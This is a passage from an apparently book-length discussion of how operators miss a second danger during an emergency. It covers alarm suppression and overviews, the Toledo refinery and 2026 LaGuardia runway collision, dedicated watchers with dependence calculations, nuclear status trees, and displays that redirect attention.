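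Some designers replace a whole group of alarms with one common alarm, so an operator sees "cooling pump trouble" instead of a dozen separate messages. But if a second fault begins in the same group, the operator may miss it, because the common alarm is already on and doesn't change. Designers usually fix this by making the common alarm flash and sound again whenever another alarm in the group is triggered. This brings back some of the noise during an alarm flood, but it is probably worth it for groups that include a serious hazard.

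### Suppressing the alarms that the first event explains

When a large pump stops, low pressure, low flow and a dozen other conditions follow, and a separate alarm for each tells the operator little. *Suppression* keeps such alarms off the main display but lets operators call them up on request. Designers can tie it to the state of the plant, so that shutting down a unit also suppresses most of its alarms. They can also program the system to show the alarm for a cause, such as the stopped pump, and suppress the alarms for its effects. *Filtering*, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report uses the term, removes alarms altogether, so operators cannot retrieve them.

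Suppose the first event produces 40 expected alarms and a second fault produces four. Without suppression, the operator must pick out four alarms from 44. If the system suppresses the expected alarms and three of the second fault's alarms are also on the suppression list, the operator sees one alarm on an almost empty screen, which is much easier to notice. But if all four are on the list, the operator sees none of them. Suppression therefore helps most with faults that look different from the first event, and it can completely hide faults that look the same, which are already the hardest to recognise.

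At Toledo, a rule that suppressed most alarms from a plant in bypass might have silenced the alarm that pointed to the source of the naphtha, though a designer could reasonably have chosen such a rule. The gas plant was officially in bypass, but the operators had not fully isolated it, and it overflowed. An operator did shelve the two high-level alarms on the gas-plant tower, three minutes before the naphtha reached the drum. The operator had seen a colleague send naphtha to the tower for storage and presumably expected a high level. The system should have let the operator silence the high-level alarms while still warning if the tower was close to overflowing.

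Experiments on suppression have had mixed results. The earlier ones, which the Commission's report reviews, include three that come close to testing a second fault:

- Baker and colleagues had seven two-person crews handle 12 simulated scenarios. The crews detected 81% of events that came early in a scenario but only 51% of those that came late. Filtering out half the alarms made little difference. The researchers had changed the display along with the filtering, so the effect of each is hard to separate.
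- Fujita tested a Japanese system with nine three-person crews. It left the less important alarms visible but changed their colour. The crews were no quicker to identify the first malfunction, but they detected the second one faster in three of the four scenarios.
- Fink and colleagues suppressed the alarms that normally follow a reactor shutdown. Operators missed half as many of the unusual alarms as they did with a conventional panel. One operator objected that the timing of the normal alarms helps a crew understand what is happening.

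The same report mainly describes the most careful experiment, by O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2000). Six two-person crews of professional nuclear operators each completed 16 runs in the Halden simulator, half of them in complex scenarios. The researchers varied how the alarms appeared, how many the system removed, and whether it suppressed unimportant alarms or moved them to a separate low-priority screen. The strongest processing cut the number of alarms by about 75%.

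Cutting the alarms had only small effects on performance, because every crew detected the disturbances and handled them well in all conditions. The researchers concluded that the alarm systems were all good enough, and that operators compensated by looking for information elsewhere. That is plausible, but each of the eight conditions had only 12 runs, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. An experiment in which crews almost never fail also can't show which design prevents failures.

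The operators' opinions were much clearer. They preferred the strongest reduction and identified no important information that it removed. They also preferred suppression to a separate low-priority screen, which they found distracting and might read by mistake, but they wanted to be able to retrieve the suppressed alarms. Their preferences deserve some weight because they had used every version. They are weaker evidence about whether suppression hides faults, because an operator who never learns of a fault has no reason to complain about the missing alarm.

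Suppression seems worth having on balance, and Fujita's result is a reason to try a less prominent colour before hiding an alarm completely. Designers who do hide an expected alarm can limit the harm by suppressing it only for as long as the first event explains it, and bringing it back if the condition lasts longer or becomes more severe. The system can also raise an alarm when an expected event, such as a valve closing, does not happen.

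### First-out displays, sounds and overviews

A *first-out* display marks which alarm in a group came first. It is useful after a shutdown, when twenty alarms may arrive within a second and the first is the best clue to the cause. The operators in O'Hara's study also valued knowing the order of alarms. But a second fault comes later, so the display draws attention to the first event instead. Designers can reduce this problem by letting the crew reset the display once they have dealt with the first cause, so that the next alarm in the group is marked as a new first.

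A distinct sound can alert an operator to a second danger while they are looking elsewhere. At Three Mile Island, the important alarms sounded like the unimportant ones, and a single button silenced all of them. But if every system has its own sound, operators must remember what each one means, and several may play at once. It seems better to reserve one or two sounds for conditions that require someone to stop and look, and to give them a separate silence button. Even then, the experiments on inattentional deafness suggest that a busy operator may not hear the sound, so the alarm should also leave a visible sign that lasts until somebody responds.

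An overview display shows the main conditions of the whole plant in one place. The Board thought that a diagram comparing the liquid entering and leaving each unit could have shown the Toledo operators where the overflow was coming from. It had already recommended such a display after the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery. An overview is probably the best protection against a masked fault, because the operator can see liquid accumulating without guessing which alarm matters.

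Overviews and fixed panels also have an advantage over scrolling lists. In an experiment by Kragt, 24 trainee chemical-plant operators performed worse with alarms listed in sequence than with a panel that gave each alarm its own place, and the gap widened as the number of alarms rose. The nuclear operators in O'Hara's study abandoned the lists when they got busy and disliked having alarms on pages they couldn't see. With a fixed panel, they could easily find important alarms, but new ones became hard to spot when too many were lit. They preferred a small panel for the key alarms and a list for the details.

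An overview can also hide a second fault if the designer put that fault's signs only on a lower-level page. The list of masked faults in the previous section is a good guide to what the overview should include. For each serious pair of faults, the overview should show at least one sign that tells them apart.

### False alarms and the meaning of silence

A setting that detects more faults usually produces more false alarms too. Because serious faults are rare, even a good detector can be wrong most of the time. If *p* is the chance of a real fault on a given shift, *h* the chance that the alarm detects it, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a shift without one, then

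share of alarms that are real = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a drum overflows once in 1,000 shifts, and its alarm detects 99% of overflows but also sounds falsely on 2% of other shifts. Over 1,000 shifts there will be about one real alarm and 20 false ones, so an operator who assumes each alarm is false will be right about 95% of the time. If engineers cut the false alarm rate to 0.2%, about one alarm in three will be real, and the operator will have a much better reason to look.

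According to the Commission's report, operators who get many false alarms lose confidence in the system and want more evidence before they act. They usually check other instruments. That is sensible on a quiet day but harder in an emergency, when they have less time and the other instruments may be misleading. Operators can also learn to disregard an accurate alarm if it stays on for eight hours and they can do nothing about it.

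Psychologists distinguish between trusting an alarm when it sounds and trusting it when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce operators' trust in the alarm when it sounds, so they respond late or not at all. After missed faults, operators trust its silence less and check the instruments for themselves.

A crew busy with one emergency has little time to check the rest of the plant, so it depends on alarms to notice a second danger. At Toledo, a configuration error had disabled the control room's alarm for flammable gas around the drum. The console still showed the gas reading, but an operator who relied on the alarms had no reason to look at it. A faulty rule for suppressing alarms has the same effect. The main screen should therefore show how many alarms the system is suppressing and for which parts of the plant, so that operators know where they can't take a lack of alarms as a sign of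 safety.

### Alarms as directions for attention

The psychologist David Woods has argued that reducing the number of alarms addresses only part of the problem. A fault in a plant keeps disturbing the process while operators diagnose it, so they have to diagnose, respond and watch for changes at the same time. Woods treats an alarm as a way of directing someone's attention, as a colleague does by pointing to a gauge. A good colleague considers what the operator is doing and how urgent the matter is before interrupting. Most alarms interrupt in the same way whatever the operator is doing, and the operator must stop work to find out whether the interruption was worthwhile.

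On this view, an alarm should let the operator judge its importance at a glance, or from the sound alone, without abandoning the current task. During an alarm flood, "Drum level high" doesn't give the operator enough information to do this. "Drum level high, rising, full in five minutes" is much better because the operator can tell how long the problem can wait. The longer message would also help with cognitive lockup, since people who have nearly finished one job need to know whether they have time to complete it.

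Woods also observed nuclear operators who went to check a display but could not say what had prompted them. They had apparently picked up a change in the room without deliberately attending to it. We can't tell from this observation how often operators miss such changes, but it is a reason to be careful when modernising a control room. Experienced operators may rely on a steady hum or the familiar pattern of lights on a panel without knowing it, so they are unlikely to mention it when a designer asks what they need. Designers can look for these cues by watching what operators do just before they turn to a display.

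### Testing the rules against a recorded flood

Engineers can test most of these choices without waiting for another emergency. They can take the alarm log from a past upset, add the alarms a simulator predicts for a second fault, and replay the combined log through the proposed rules. They then count how many of the second fault's alarms remain on the main screen, how soon the first one appears, and how many others arrive in the same ten minutes.

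The Toledo log already contains both events. The engineers would check whether the flow alarm from the gas plant was still visible at 6:10 p.m., and whether it appeared once or dozens of times. They should repeat the test with the gas plant marked as shut down, because a rule that depends on the plant's state may give a different result. If a rule removes every sign of a serious second fault, they should change the rule or install an automatic shut-off for that fault.

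## Giving someone outside the emergency the job of watching

People handling an emergency are often too busy to attend to even a readable alarm, so a manager may want someone with no part in the response to watch everything else. On the night of 22 March 2026, the control tower at LaGuardia Airport in New York had nobody to spare for this. One of its two controllers was coordinating an emergency, and the other cleared a fire truck to cross a runway, where a landing jet hit it.

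### The LaGuardia runway collision

In the primary event, an aircraft abandoned two takeoffs, and its crew then declared an emergency near a terminal. The aircraft was a United Airlines jet with a strong odour in the cabin, according to WTOP News' *Seconds before LaGuardia crash, controller cleared the fire truck to cross* (2026). Six rescue vehicles and a police vehicle set out to help, and their route crossed runway 4.

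In the tower, a local controller handles the runways and the aircraft near the airport, and a ground controller handles the taxiways. That night the ground controller was also the controller-in-charge, whose duties included monitoring the volume and flow of traffic. While the ground controller coordinated the emergency, the local controller gave the radio instructions on both frequencies. The times below come from the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026).

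| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:31:42 | The crew near the terminal declares an emergency. |
| 11:35:07 | The local controller clears an Air Canada Express jet, five miles out, to land on runway 4. |
| 11:35:47 | A rescue vehicle calls the tower, but another transmission on the same frequency obscures the call. |
| 11:36:44 | The local controller asks which vehicle needs to cross a runway. |
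| 11:36:51 | Red warning lights come on where the taxiway meets runway 4. |
| 11:37:04 | The local controller clears "Truck 1 and company" to cross. The jet is about 130 feet above the ground and 4,400 feet from the crossing. |
| 11:37:12 | The local controller gives another aircraft a taxi instruction, then immediately tells Truck 1 to stop. |
| 11:37:17 | The jet's main wheels touch down. |
| 11:37:20 | The local controller tells Truck 1 to stop again. It is just over 100 feet from the runway, moving at 29 mph. |
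| About 11:37:24 | The jet hits the truck at roughly 100 mph. |

Both pilots died. Thirty-nine people went to hospital, six of them with serious injuries.

The local controller cleared the truck 117 seconds after clearing the jet, and tried to stop the truck about eight seconds later. A man in Truck 1 heard "stop stop stop" but did not know who the words were for. He understood when he heard the truck's name, and then saw that the truck had already entered the runway.

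The tower also had a surface radar system that should sound an alert when it predicts a collision on a runway, but it gave none. None of the seven vehicles carried a transponder, a device that would have identified it to the system, and they were waiting so close together that their radar echoes kept merging and separating. The display showed two targets instead of seven. The system had no reliable track of the truck to compare with the jet's. The vehicles responding to the first emergency therefore helped to prevent an alert about the second danger.

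The red lights on the taxiway depend on the same system, but they need only the track of the landing aircraft. They worked, coming on 13 seconds before the controller cleared the truck and staying on until the truck reached the edge of the runway. The NTSB has not yet explained why the truck drove past them.

The National Transportation Safety Board has not given a probable cause for the collision. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, warned against "pointing fingers at controllers and saying distraction was involved", and said the tower had a heavy workload. KSL's *2 air traffic controllers left work early the night of crash* reports that eighteen minutes after the collision, a controller told a pilot over the radio that they had been dealing with an emergency and "I messed up". That remark doesn't explain what went wrong. The controller might have forgotten the jet, misjudged how close it was,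 or been thinking of a different aircraft, and each of these would need a different remedy.

### Who was in the tower

The two controllers had about 18 and 19 years in the job, and both were qualified for every position in the tower. Two was the planned number for the overnight shift. The FAA has required at least two since 2018, after several controllers fell asleep while working alone, according to WTOP News. The rule is a sensible protection against sleep, but it was not written for emergencies, and a shift of two has no spare person once an emergency takes up one controller's time.

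LaGuardia had a stricter rule. After a 1997 collision there between a private jet and a vehicle, the tower adopted procedures against combining the local and ground positions before midnight. According to Newsmax's *Report Flags Staffing Issue in Deadly LaGuardia Collision* (2026), which relies on a document seen by Reuters, the 2023 version barred combining them until midnight or 90 minutes into the shift, whichever was later. The tower was also supposed to separate the positions again if traffic grew. Seventy flights took off or landed between 10 p.m. and the later collision, compared with an average of 53 for that period since 2022.

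The tower may have broken this rule even though each position was assigned its own controller. One controller was giving the instructions for both positions because the other was busy with the emergency. A roster would not have shown this, so anyone checking such a rule needs to ask who is actually doing each job.

In August 2026 it emerged that two other controllers had gone home before the collision. The FAA determined that they had left an hour early and was moving to fire them, according to ABC7's *2 air traffic controllers left early* (2026). Controllers call this an "early shove", and it is not uncommon in a workforce where many people work six days a week. The news accounts do not give the scheduled end of their shift, so it is unclear whether they would still have been in the tower at 11:37. Even if they had, neither would necessarily have been watching runway 4. The NTSB was still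 investigating in October, according to AVweb's *Business Jet Takes Off Without Clearance At LaGuardia*.

The main ways for a manager to keep somebody watching are to divide the work between two people, keep a third person out of the response, or call in help.

### Dividing the work between two people

At all times on an airline flight, one pilot flies and the other, called the *pilot monitoring*, watches the flight path and the aircraft's systems. Under the FAA's 2017 guidance on pilot monitoring, the second pilot should call out any deviation and intervene if necessary. The flying pilot remains responsible for the aircraft when the autopilot is on. Before doing something distracting, the flying pilot should hand over control, and the other pilot should accept it aloud.

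This guidance addresses the problem on flight 401, where both pilots were busy with the light. Under the modern rule, the first officer would have had to hand control of the aircraft to the captain before reaching for the bulb, and the captain would then have had to leave the bulb alone.

Assigning one pilot to monitor works least well during an emergency, because that pilot usually also runs the checklists and talks on the radio, and both jobs grow when something breaks. The monitoring pilot may then do most of the work on the primary event, leaving the flying pilot to watch the flight path alone. Something similar happened at LaGuardia, where one controller's work grew and the other took on the rest.

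During an emergency, two people can probably watch one important thing constantly, but they are unlikely to cover everything. The manager should therefore decide beforehand what that one thing is. In an aircraft it is the flight path, and in a tower it might be the runway in use. Other work may have to stop. For instance, a controller who has taken on a colleague's frequency could make taxiing aircraft wait, or send an arriving aircraft round again before letting vehicles cross the runway. Delays and extra circuits carry their own risks, but they leave one person with less to remember.

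### Keeping a third person out of the response

Qantas flight 32 is a well-known example of an emergency with people to spare. On 4 November 2010, soon after the Airbus A380 left Singapore with 469 people aboard, one of its engines burst, and the fragments damaged the wing and many of the aircraft's systems. Five pilots were in the cockpit: the usual captain, first officer and second officer, a captain training to assess other pilots, and another captain supervising the training.

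According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2013 report on the accident, the crew used some of this extra capacity during the approximately 50 minutes they needed to complete the initial procedures for the messages on their displays. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the damage, where a passenger who was also a Qantas pilot pointed out a tail-camera picture that appeared to show fluid leaking from the left wing. The crew landed safely in Singapore, and nobody was hurt.

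The second officer could collect this information because others were flying the aircraft and working through the messages. However, the case is limited evidence for having a dedicated watcher, because nobody can say how a crew of two or three would have managed. The second officer was also investigating the primary event, not looking for an unrelated danger. Two of the five pilots were there only because of a training check, so an airline could not count on having them.

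Having extra people does not guarantee that one of them will keep watch. Flight 401 had a flight engineer as well as two pilots, but the captain sent him below to inspect the landing gear. Giving someone the job of watching is most likely to fail in the same way, when colleagues ask that person to help with the emergency. The watcher looks idle, often has useful skills and is sitting a few feet from people who need help, so only an unusually disciplined team would never ask.

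A manager can make this less likely by naming the watcher before any emergency and giving that person no task in the response. The FAA's rule for handing over an aircraft would also work well here. The watcher could help with the emergency only after someone else had accepted the watch aloud, and would keep watching if nobody could accept it. US nuclear plants have a roughly similar post, the shift technical advisor.

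A watcher who stays out of the response can still misjudge a warning sign or be ignored. The Miami controller dismissed flight 401's low altitude reading without knowing what was happening in the cockpit, and the captain of flight 173 carried on despite his engineer's warnings. An outside watcher therefore needs regular updates on the emergency and the authority to make the person in charge stop and answer.

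The watcher also needs a view that shows the danger. At LaGuardia, a third person watching the surface radar would have seen only two vehicles when there were seven. Someone looking out of the window might have done better. The driver of another rescue vehicle did see the jet and called "stop" on the radio, but only after the controller had cleared the trucks to cross.

Boredom is another problem. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, describe how nuclear operators look for abnormal readings that have no alarm. Operators scan most actively, and are most likely to find a problem, when they first check the panels. Their chance of finding one soon becomes low because they tire and stop expecting anything. This is a reason to restart the watch with a full check of every display when an emergency begins, and to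 change the watcher during a long one.

### Calling in help

Most organisations can't afford to keep an idle expert on every shift, so they plan to call someone in. Several controllers told Reuters, in the article Newsmax carried, that managers would typically bring in other controllers or ask them to stay late on a night as busy as the one at LaGuardia.

A helper may arrive too late. The collision happened less than six minutes after the emergency was declared, so somebody at home could not have helped, but somebody in a break room might have. Planners can compare how long a helper needs to arrive and understand the situation with how quickly the fastest serious danger could develop. For example, a helper who needs 20 minutes can't protect against a tank overflow that could happen in 10.

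Asking for help also takes attention, and operators who need help have little to spare. They may not realise how overloaded they are, or they may expect to finish soon. It is better to make the call automatic. Any declared emergency could bring a named person to the control room, who can leave if there is nothing to do. Some of these calls will waste people's time, and if a manager complains about false alarms, people will soon stop coming.

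The newcomer should first take over the watch or the routine work and leave the emergency to the people who already understand it, because briefing someone to join the diagnosis takes up those people's time. But a newcomer who doesn't share the crew's assumptions can also help with the diagnosis. At Three Mile Island, the supervisor arriving for the next shift apparently did so after the crew had spent two hours believing that the relief valve was shut.

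### How much a second watcher adds

Suppose two people each miss a signal 40% of the time, roughly the rate for pilots coping with windshear. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. But people in the same room hear the same conversation, look at the same screens and form the same expectations. *Dependence* is the degree to which one person's miss makes a colleague's miss more likely.

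Swain and Guttmann divide dependence into five levels, from zero to complete. They mainly had successive tasks by one person in mind, but they also discuss one person checking another's work, and they call full independence in that case "most unusual". Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that a single formula covers all five levels:

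chance that the second person misses, once the first has missed = *k* + *a*(1 − *k*)

Here *k* is the second person's miss rate when working independently, and *a* is the degree of dependence, which is 0 at zero dependence, 1/20 at low, 1/7 at moderate, 1/2 at high and 1 at complete. Multiplying the result by the first person's miss rate gives the chance that both miss.

If two people would each miss 40% of signals when working independently, and dependence between them is high, the second person's chance of missing a signal that the first has missed is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The chance that both miss it is 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%. The table adds a case in which the second person is outside the emergency and would miss only 10% of signals when working independently. The 10% is an assumption, but it is compatible with the results of the quiet landings in the windshear experiment.

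| Dependence | Both miss, if the second person's own rate is 40% | Both miss, if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 16% | 4% |
| Low | 17% | 6% |
| Moderate | 19% | 9% |
| High | 28% | 22% |
| Complete | 40% | 40% |

These figures are illustrative and don't predict how often people in a particular control room would miss a danger. They show why it matters where the second person sits and what that person is doing. A more alert watcher helps a lot when dependence is low but little when it is high. At high dependence, cutting the second person's miss rate from 40% to 10% lowers the chance that both people miss the danger only from 28% to 22%. A manager could do slightly better by keeping two equally fallible people and reducing their dependence from high to moderate.

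Adding more people to the group handling the emergency is a poor substitute for having someone outside it keep watch. Swain and Guttmann simplify longer chains by assuming that each failure depends only on the one before it. On that assumption, three people at high dependence would all miss about 20% of signals (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7), roughly the same as two people at moderate dependence. This may still overstate how much the third person helps, because both colleagues could influence them.

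Dependence makes an even larger difference when people are very reliable. If two people each miss 1% of signals, both will miss the same signal 1 time in 10,000 at zero dependence, but about 1 time in 200 at high dependence. Anyone who multiplies two small miss rates in a safety case should therefore explain why the two people would fail independently.

The formula has a weak foundation. Yang and Park point out that nobody documented a technical basis for the values of *a*, and that the handbook recommended revising them as data became available. Yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Swain and Guttmann admit there are no set rules for choosing among low, moderate and high dependence, so two careful analysts could easily disagree. The NRC has since developed another model, in which analysts consider how a first failure changes the context of later actions.

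Yang and Park tried to estimate *a* from the errors of students operating a simplified nuclear simulator. Their estimates for eight example pairs of actions range from about 20% to 100%, and each rests on only one or two joint failures among 12 to 16 students. Dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions involved different parts of the display. This slightly supports giving a second watcher a separate screen, but the results are preliminary and concern one person's successive actions rather than two people watching together.

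Until better data exist, a manager has to judge the level of dependence from the working arrangements. Dependence might be low for a watcher in another room who has a separate source of information and takes no part in the discussion. It might be moderate for someone in the same room with a separate screen and no other job, and it is probably high for someone who follows the crew's discussion and uses the crew's screens. If the watcher is helping to fix the first problem, dependence may be close to complete, and the watcher then adds almost nothing.

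A site could also estimate dependence from its own drills, using Yang and Park's method. Suppose the first person misses the signal in 16 drills and the second person misses it in 10 of those, while the second person's miss rate in separate solo drills is 40%. If their misses were independent, we would expect 6.4 joint misses. The excess is 3.6 out of a possible 9.6, so *a* is about 0.38, between moderate and high. But 16 misses are far too few for a reliable estimate. The 95% Wilson interval for 10 out of 16 runs from about 39% to 81%, a range that includes zero dependence and extends somewhat above high dependence. A site that runs a few drills a year should give the watcher a separate screen and keep that person out of the response without waiting for a good estimate.

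## Writing procedures that bring attention back to the whole system

Someone who monitors a separate screen and takes no part in the response still has to know what to watch. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US nuclear industry settled on a short list of conditions that must hold whatever has gone wrong. The crew follows a procedure for the fault it has diagnosed while someone checks the list. If one of these conditions is in serious trouble, the crew stops that procedure and deals with the condition.

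### Watching functions instead of faults

The engineers Corcoran, Porter and colleagues explained the reasoning in *The Critical Safety Functions and Plant Operation* (1981). They expected the next serious accident to differ from Three Mile Island, so they thought it unwise to concentrate improvements on that one sequence. A prediction of how an accident will unfold becomes less reliable if the initial event, the plant's design or condition, or the operators' actions differ from what the analysts assumed. But a crew that can't identify the fault can still protect the plant if it knows which functions to keep going. Plants usually have at least two ways to perform each function, so the crew can try another without knowing why the first failed.

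The companies that own Westinghouse reactors turned this idea into emergency guidelines. Westinghouse had already revised its emergency instructions in 1979 and written another set in 1980, according to Westinghouse's *Procedures Development and Maintenance*. The owners' group sent the version described here to the NRC in November 1983. *Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985) explains how the Farley plant in Alabama applied it. Three physical barriers hold in the radioactive material: the fuel and its metal cladding, the pressurised vessel and pipes of the reactor, and the containment building. Six critical safety functions protect those barriers, in this order of priority:

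| Priority | Function | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subcriticality | The nuclear chain reaction stays shut down |
| 2 | Core cooling | Enough water reaches the fuel to carry away its heat |
| 3 | Heat sink | The steam generators can take heat from the reactor water |
| 4 | Integrity | The reactor vessel does not crack from being too cold under pressure |
| 5 | Containment | The building around the reactor stays intact |
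| 6 | Inventory | The reactor system holds the right amount of water |

Corcoran and colleagues list ten functions instead of six, and the NRC's requirements for control-room displays have five headings. According to the Farley document, such differences are usually a matter of wording, but some are real. The ten also cover indirect releases of radioactivity and the supporting systems that the other functions need, neither of which has a separate entry among the six.

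### How a status tree works

For each function, the operator works through a *status tree*, a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a colour. The tree for core cooling at Farley has three questions:

1. Do at least five of the thermometers at the top of the core read more than 1,200°F? If so, the result is red. At that temperature most of the water has already gone, and the fuel is heating steam.
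2. If not, is the water leaving the core more than 23°F below its boiling point? If so, the result is green.
3. If not, do at least five thermometers read more than 700°F? If so, the result is orange. Otherwise it is yellow.

The colour determines what the crew does next.

| Colour | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Red | The function is in jeopardy | Stop the current procedure and restore the function immediately |
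| Orange | The function faces a severe challenge | Check the remaining trees, then stop the current procedure and restore the highest-priority orange function |
| Yellow | The function is not fully satisfied | Continue or respond, as the operator chooses |
| Green | The function is satisfied | Continue |

Suppose a crew is following the procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube when the core-cooling tree turns orange. The operator keeps checking the other trees and finds that containment is red. The crew stops what it is doing and works on containment, because any red result takes priority over any orange one. If core cooling then turns red too, the crew switches to core cooling, which is higher on the list.

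This should help with cognitive lockup, because people who have nearly finished a job no longer have to decide whether another problem is worth switching to. But the order is a simplification. It ranks functions mainly by the barrier they protect, and the colours show urgency only roughly. Two functions can both be red when the loss of one will cause harm in five minutes and the loss of the other in an hour, and the crew must still go first to whichever is higher on the list.

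Resuming the abandoned procedure can also be dangerous. In one scenario in the simulator study by Roth and colleagues, the plant lost the feedwater to its steam generators, and the crews restored it. As the rules required, they then returned to the procedure they had been using before, but some of its steps would have cut off the water again. Most crews noticed this and did not follow those steps. The guidelines' background material covered this situation and left it to the operators' judgement. A procedure writer could make the return safer by adding a question at that point, such as "Which of the remaining steps would reverse what you have just done?"

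### Who checks the trees

Two NRC requirements from the same period support the checks. One is the safety parameter display, a screen that shows what the NRC calls a minimum set of plant variables critical to safety. The other is the shift technical advisor, someone on each shift with engineering training who helps the crew assess an accident. At many plants, the advisor also checks the status trees. The NRC first saw the post as a short-term way to get engineering knowledge into the control room.

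In 1986 the NRC let plants either keep a separate advisor or give the job to one of the senior operators the shift already needed. Combining the jobs saves a salary, and a senior operator may understand the plant better than a separate advisor would. But it also gives the person who should be watching the whole plant a part in handling the emergency. By the argument of the previous section, this probably raises dependence, so a plant that combines the jobs should say who takes over the checks when the senior operator is busy.

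A computer can take over most of the checking. According to Westinghouse's *Design Process of the Farley Status Tree Monitoring System Displays*, the designers of Farley's computer system wanted to free the operator from continuously checking paper trees. They put a small summary of all six functions on every relevant screen, so that an operator studying one system would still see trouble in another. They also recognised that the computer's messages would now work like alarms, so operators had to be able to notice a change, verify it and find the right response. The designers agreed that the result was easy to understand and not misleading, but they were judging their own work, and their opinion can't replace a test.

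### What the trees catch and what they miss

A status tree can catch a masked fault because operators can answer its questions without knowing the cause. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the emergency water because the level in the pressuriser was high. That reactor was of a different make, but Farley's second core-cooling question would have exposed the mistake fairly early, since the water in the core had reached its boiling point. The Farley document tells operators to keep the emergency water flowing in that case, and the Three Mile Island operators could have done so without knowing about the stuck valve.

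However, the result would have been only yellow until the core got much hotter. The same weakness applies to the hidden tube rupture in the Halden simulator. At Farley, a water level of 75% or more in any steam generator turns the heat-sink tree yellow, and the document names a ruptured tube as a possible cause. This check would have worked without any sign of radiation. But a yellow result allows the crew to carry on, and some crews don't use their discretion. In another of Roth and colleagues' scenarios, a caution in the procedure allowed operators to start a safety system if conditions got worse. Most crews did not realise they had this choice, and most let conditions worsen until they reached a more explicit limit. A yellow result probably needs a time limit, after which somebody must either respond or give a reason for waiting.

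Bad sensors can make a tree useless. Farley's designers required five high readings so that one or two broken thermometers could not produce a false red. When conditions inside the containment might make the instruments inaccurate, they raised the 23°F margin to 189°F at one unit and 223°F at the other. But requiring five high readings does not protect against thermometers that read too low.

The heat-sink tree is more vulnerable. It first checks whether at least one steam generator has a level above 6%. If none does, it checks whether enough feedwater is flowing, and it turns red if the flow is too low. One gauge stuck at a normal level, like the faulty gauges in Halden's feedwater scenario, would therefore keep the tree from turning red even if the plant had no feedwater. The other gauges could still turn it yellow.

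Under Westinghouse's rules, operators must verify a red or orange result before acting on it, which guards against false alarms, but they don't have the same reason to verify a green one. With paper trees, operators read the control-room meters themselves and could judge from a needle's behaviour whether to trust it. They lost that habit with the computer, so the designers added screens showing the sensor readings behind each result. An operator too busy to work through a paper tree may well be too busy to open those screens. A better safeguard is to have the computer compare two different kinds of measurement, such as level and flow, and mark the result as doubtful when they conflict.

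**Faults outside the list** get no colour. The six functions cover a reactor that is supposed to be shut down, so they don't cover normal running, used fuel in a storage pool, or a fire that threatens people but not the reactor. A list written for one kind of harm can leave another unwatched, which matters to anyone who copies the method.

One remedy is to display physical relationships, such as whether the water entering a vessel matches the water leaving it, so that operators can see something is wrong without a rule for that fault. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) describes a test of such displays with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator. In a related paper that year, Burns and colleagues reported that the displays improved operators' awareness of the plant in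 scenarios without a procedure, mainly while they were still detecting the problem, but made little difference in scenarios with one. The displays therefore seem more like a supplement to status trees than a replacement.

**Skipped checks** are a more ordinary failure. Before their main study, Roth and colleagues watched a few crews of training instructors handle simulated emergencies. These crews assessed the wider situation mainly when their procedures demanded little of them. The evidence is indirect, since checking a status tree is itself a written task and may hold up better under pressure than open-ended thinking. But it is a good reason not to give the checks to the person reading out the main procedure. Even crews working full-time on one function could miss a problem elsewhere. While crews tried to restore the feedwater, a relief valve was leaking, and its effects looked much like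 those of the cooling they had started themselves. Most crews found the leak, but in each of the four scenarios at least one crew, or about 10%, had difficulty identifying the problem.

### Pauses and stopping points

Workplaces without status trees can use a timer. Some anaesthetists learn the rule "ten seconds for ten minutes", which means stopping for ten seconds to agree on what is happening and plan the next ten minutes. A crew that reviews the whole system every ten minutes will find a new problem five minutes late on average and ten minutes late at worst, or twenty at worst if it skips one review. A crew that has to catch a tank overflow within eight minutes therefore needs an alarm or a full-time watcher as well.

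Pauses can also come at the wrong moment. Landman and colleagues (2020) taught airline pilots a short routine for calming down and assessing the situation after a surprise. In a simulator, they tended to make better decisions than a control group, but their immediate responses tended to be worse, apparently because some put the routine ahead of flying the aircraft. A crew should do whatever can't wait before pausing to review the situation.

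A checklist can instead have fixed stopping points. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has three: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals introduced the checklist. But Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths or complications at 101 hospitals in Ontario. Staff in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without stopping to think, though other differences between the studies could also explain the results. Neither study measured whether anyone noticed a second danger during an emergency.

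Stopping points come between jobs, when it is easy to switch tasks, but a crew that is stuck never reaches the next one. A timer would have gone off during the ten minutes that the Halden crew spent on a single step, before the crew reached a stopping point. It therefore makes sense to use both and review the system at whichever comes first.

### Removing the display that holds the operator's attention

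Frédéric Dehais, who led the windshear experiment, has also tested a more forceful method. When a pilot fixates on one instrument, the system removes it for a few seconds and shows a short message in its place. The pilot can no longer see the instrument, and the message appears where the pilot is already looking.

Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron tested this in *GHOST* (2003) with pilots in a flight simulator who were inclined to press on towards a landing in poor visibility. Pilots who got the interruption were more willing to give up the landing than those who did not. The result is encouraging, but an experimenter at another computer decided when to interrupt, so the experiment did not test whether a machine could tell who needed it. The message also gave the pilots information, so the removal may not account for the whole effect.

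A milder version leaves the display in place. In *Red Alert* (2020), Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais covered the whole screen with a faint orange-red flash for 0.3 seconds when a notification appeared. Twenty-two air traffic controllers, who had not been told what the flash meant, worked through demanding scenarios with and without it. They noticed more notifications and responded faster with the flash. The half who guessed its purpose noticed 91.7% of the notifications, which suggests controllers should learn about it beforehand. The flash could only signal events the software had already detected, so it would not help with a fault that had no alarm.

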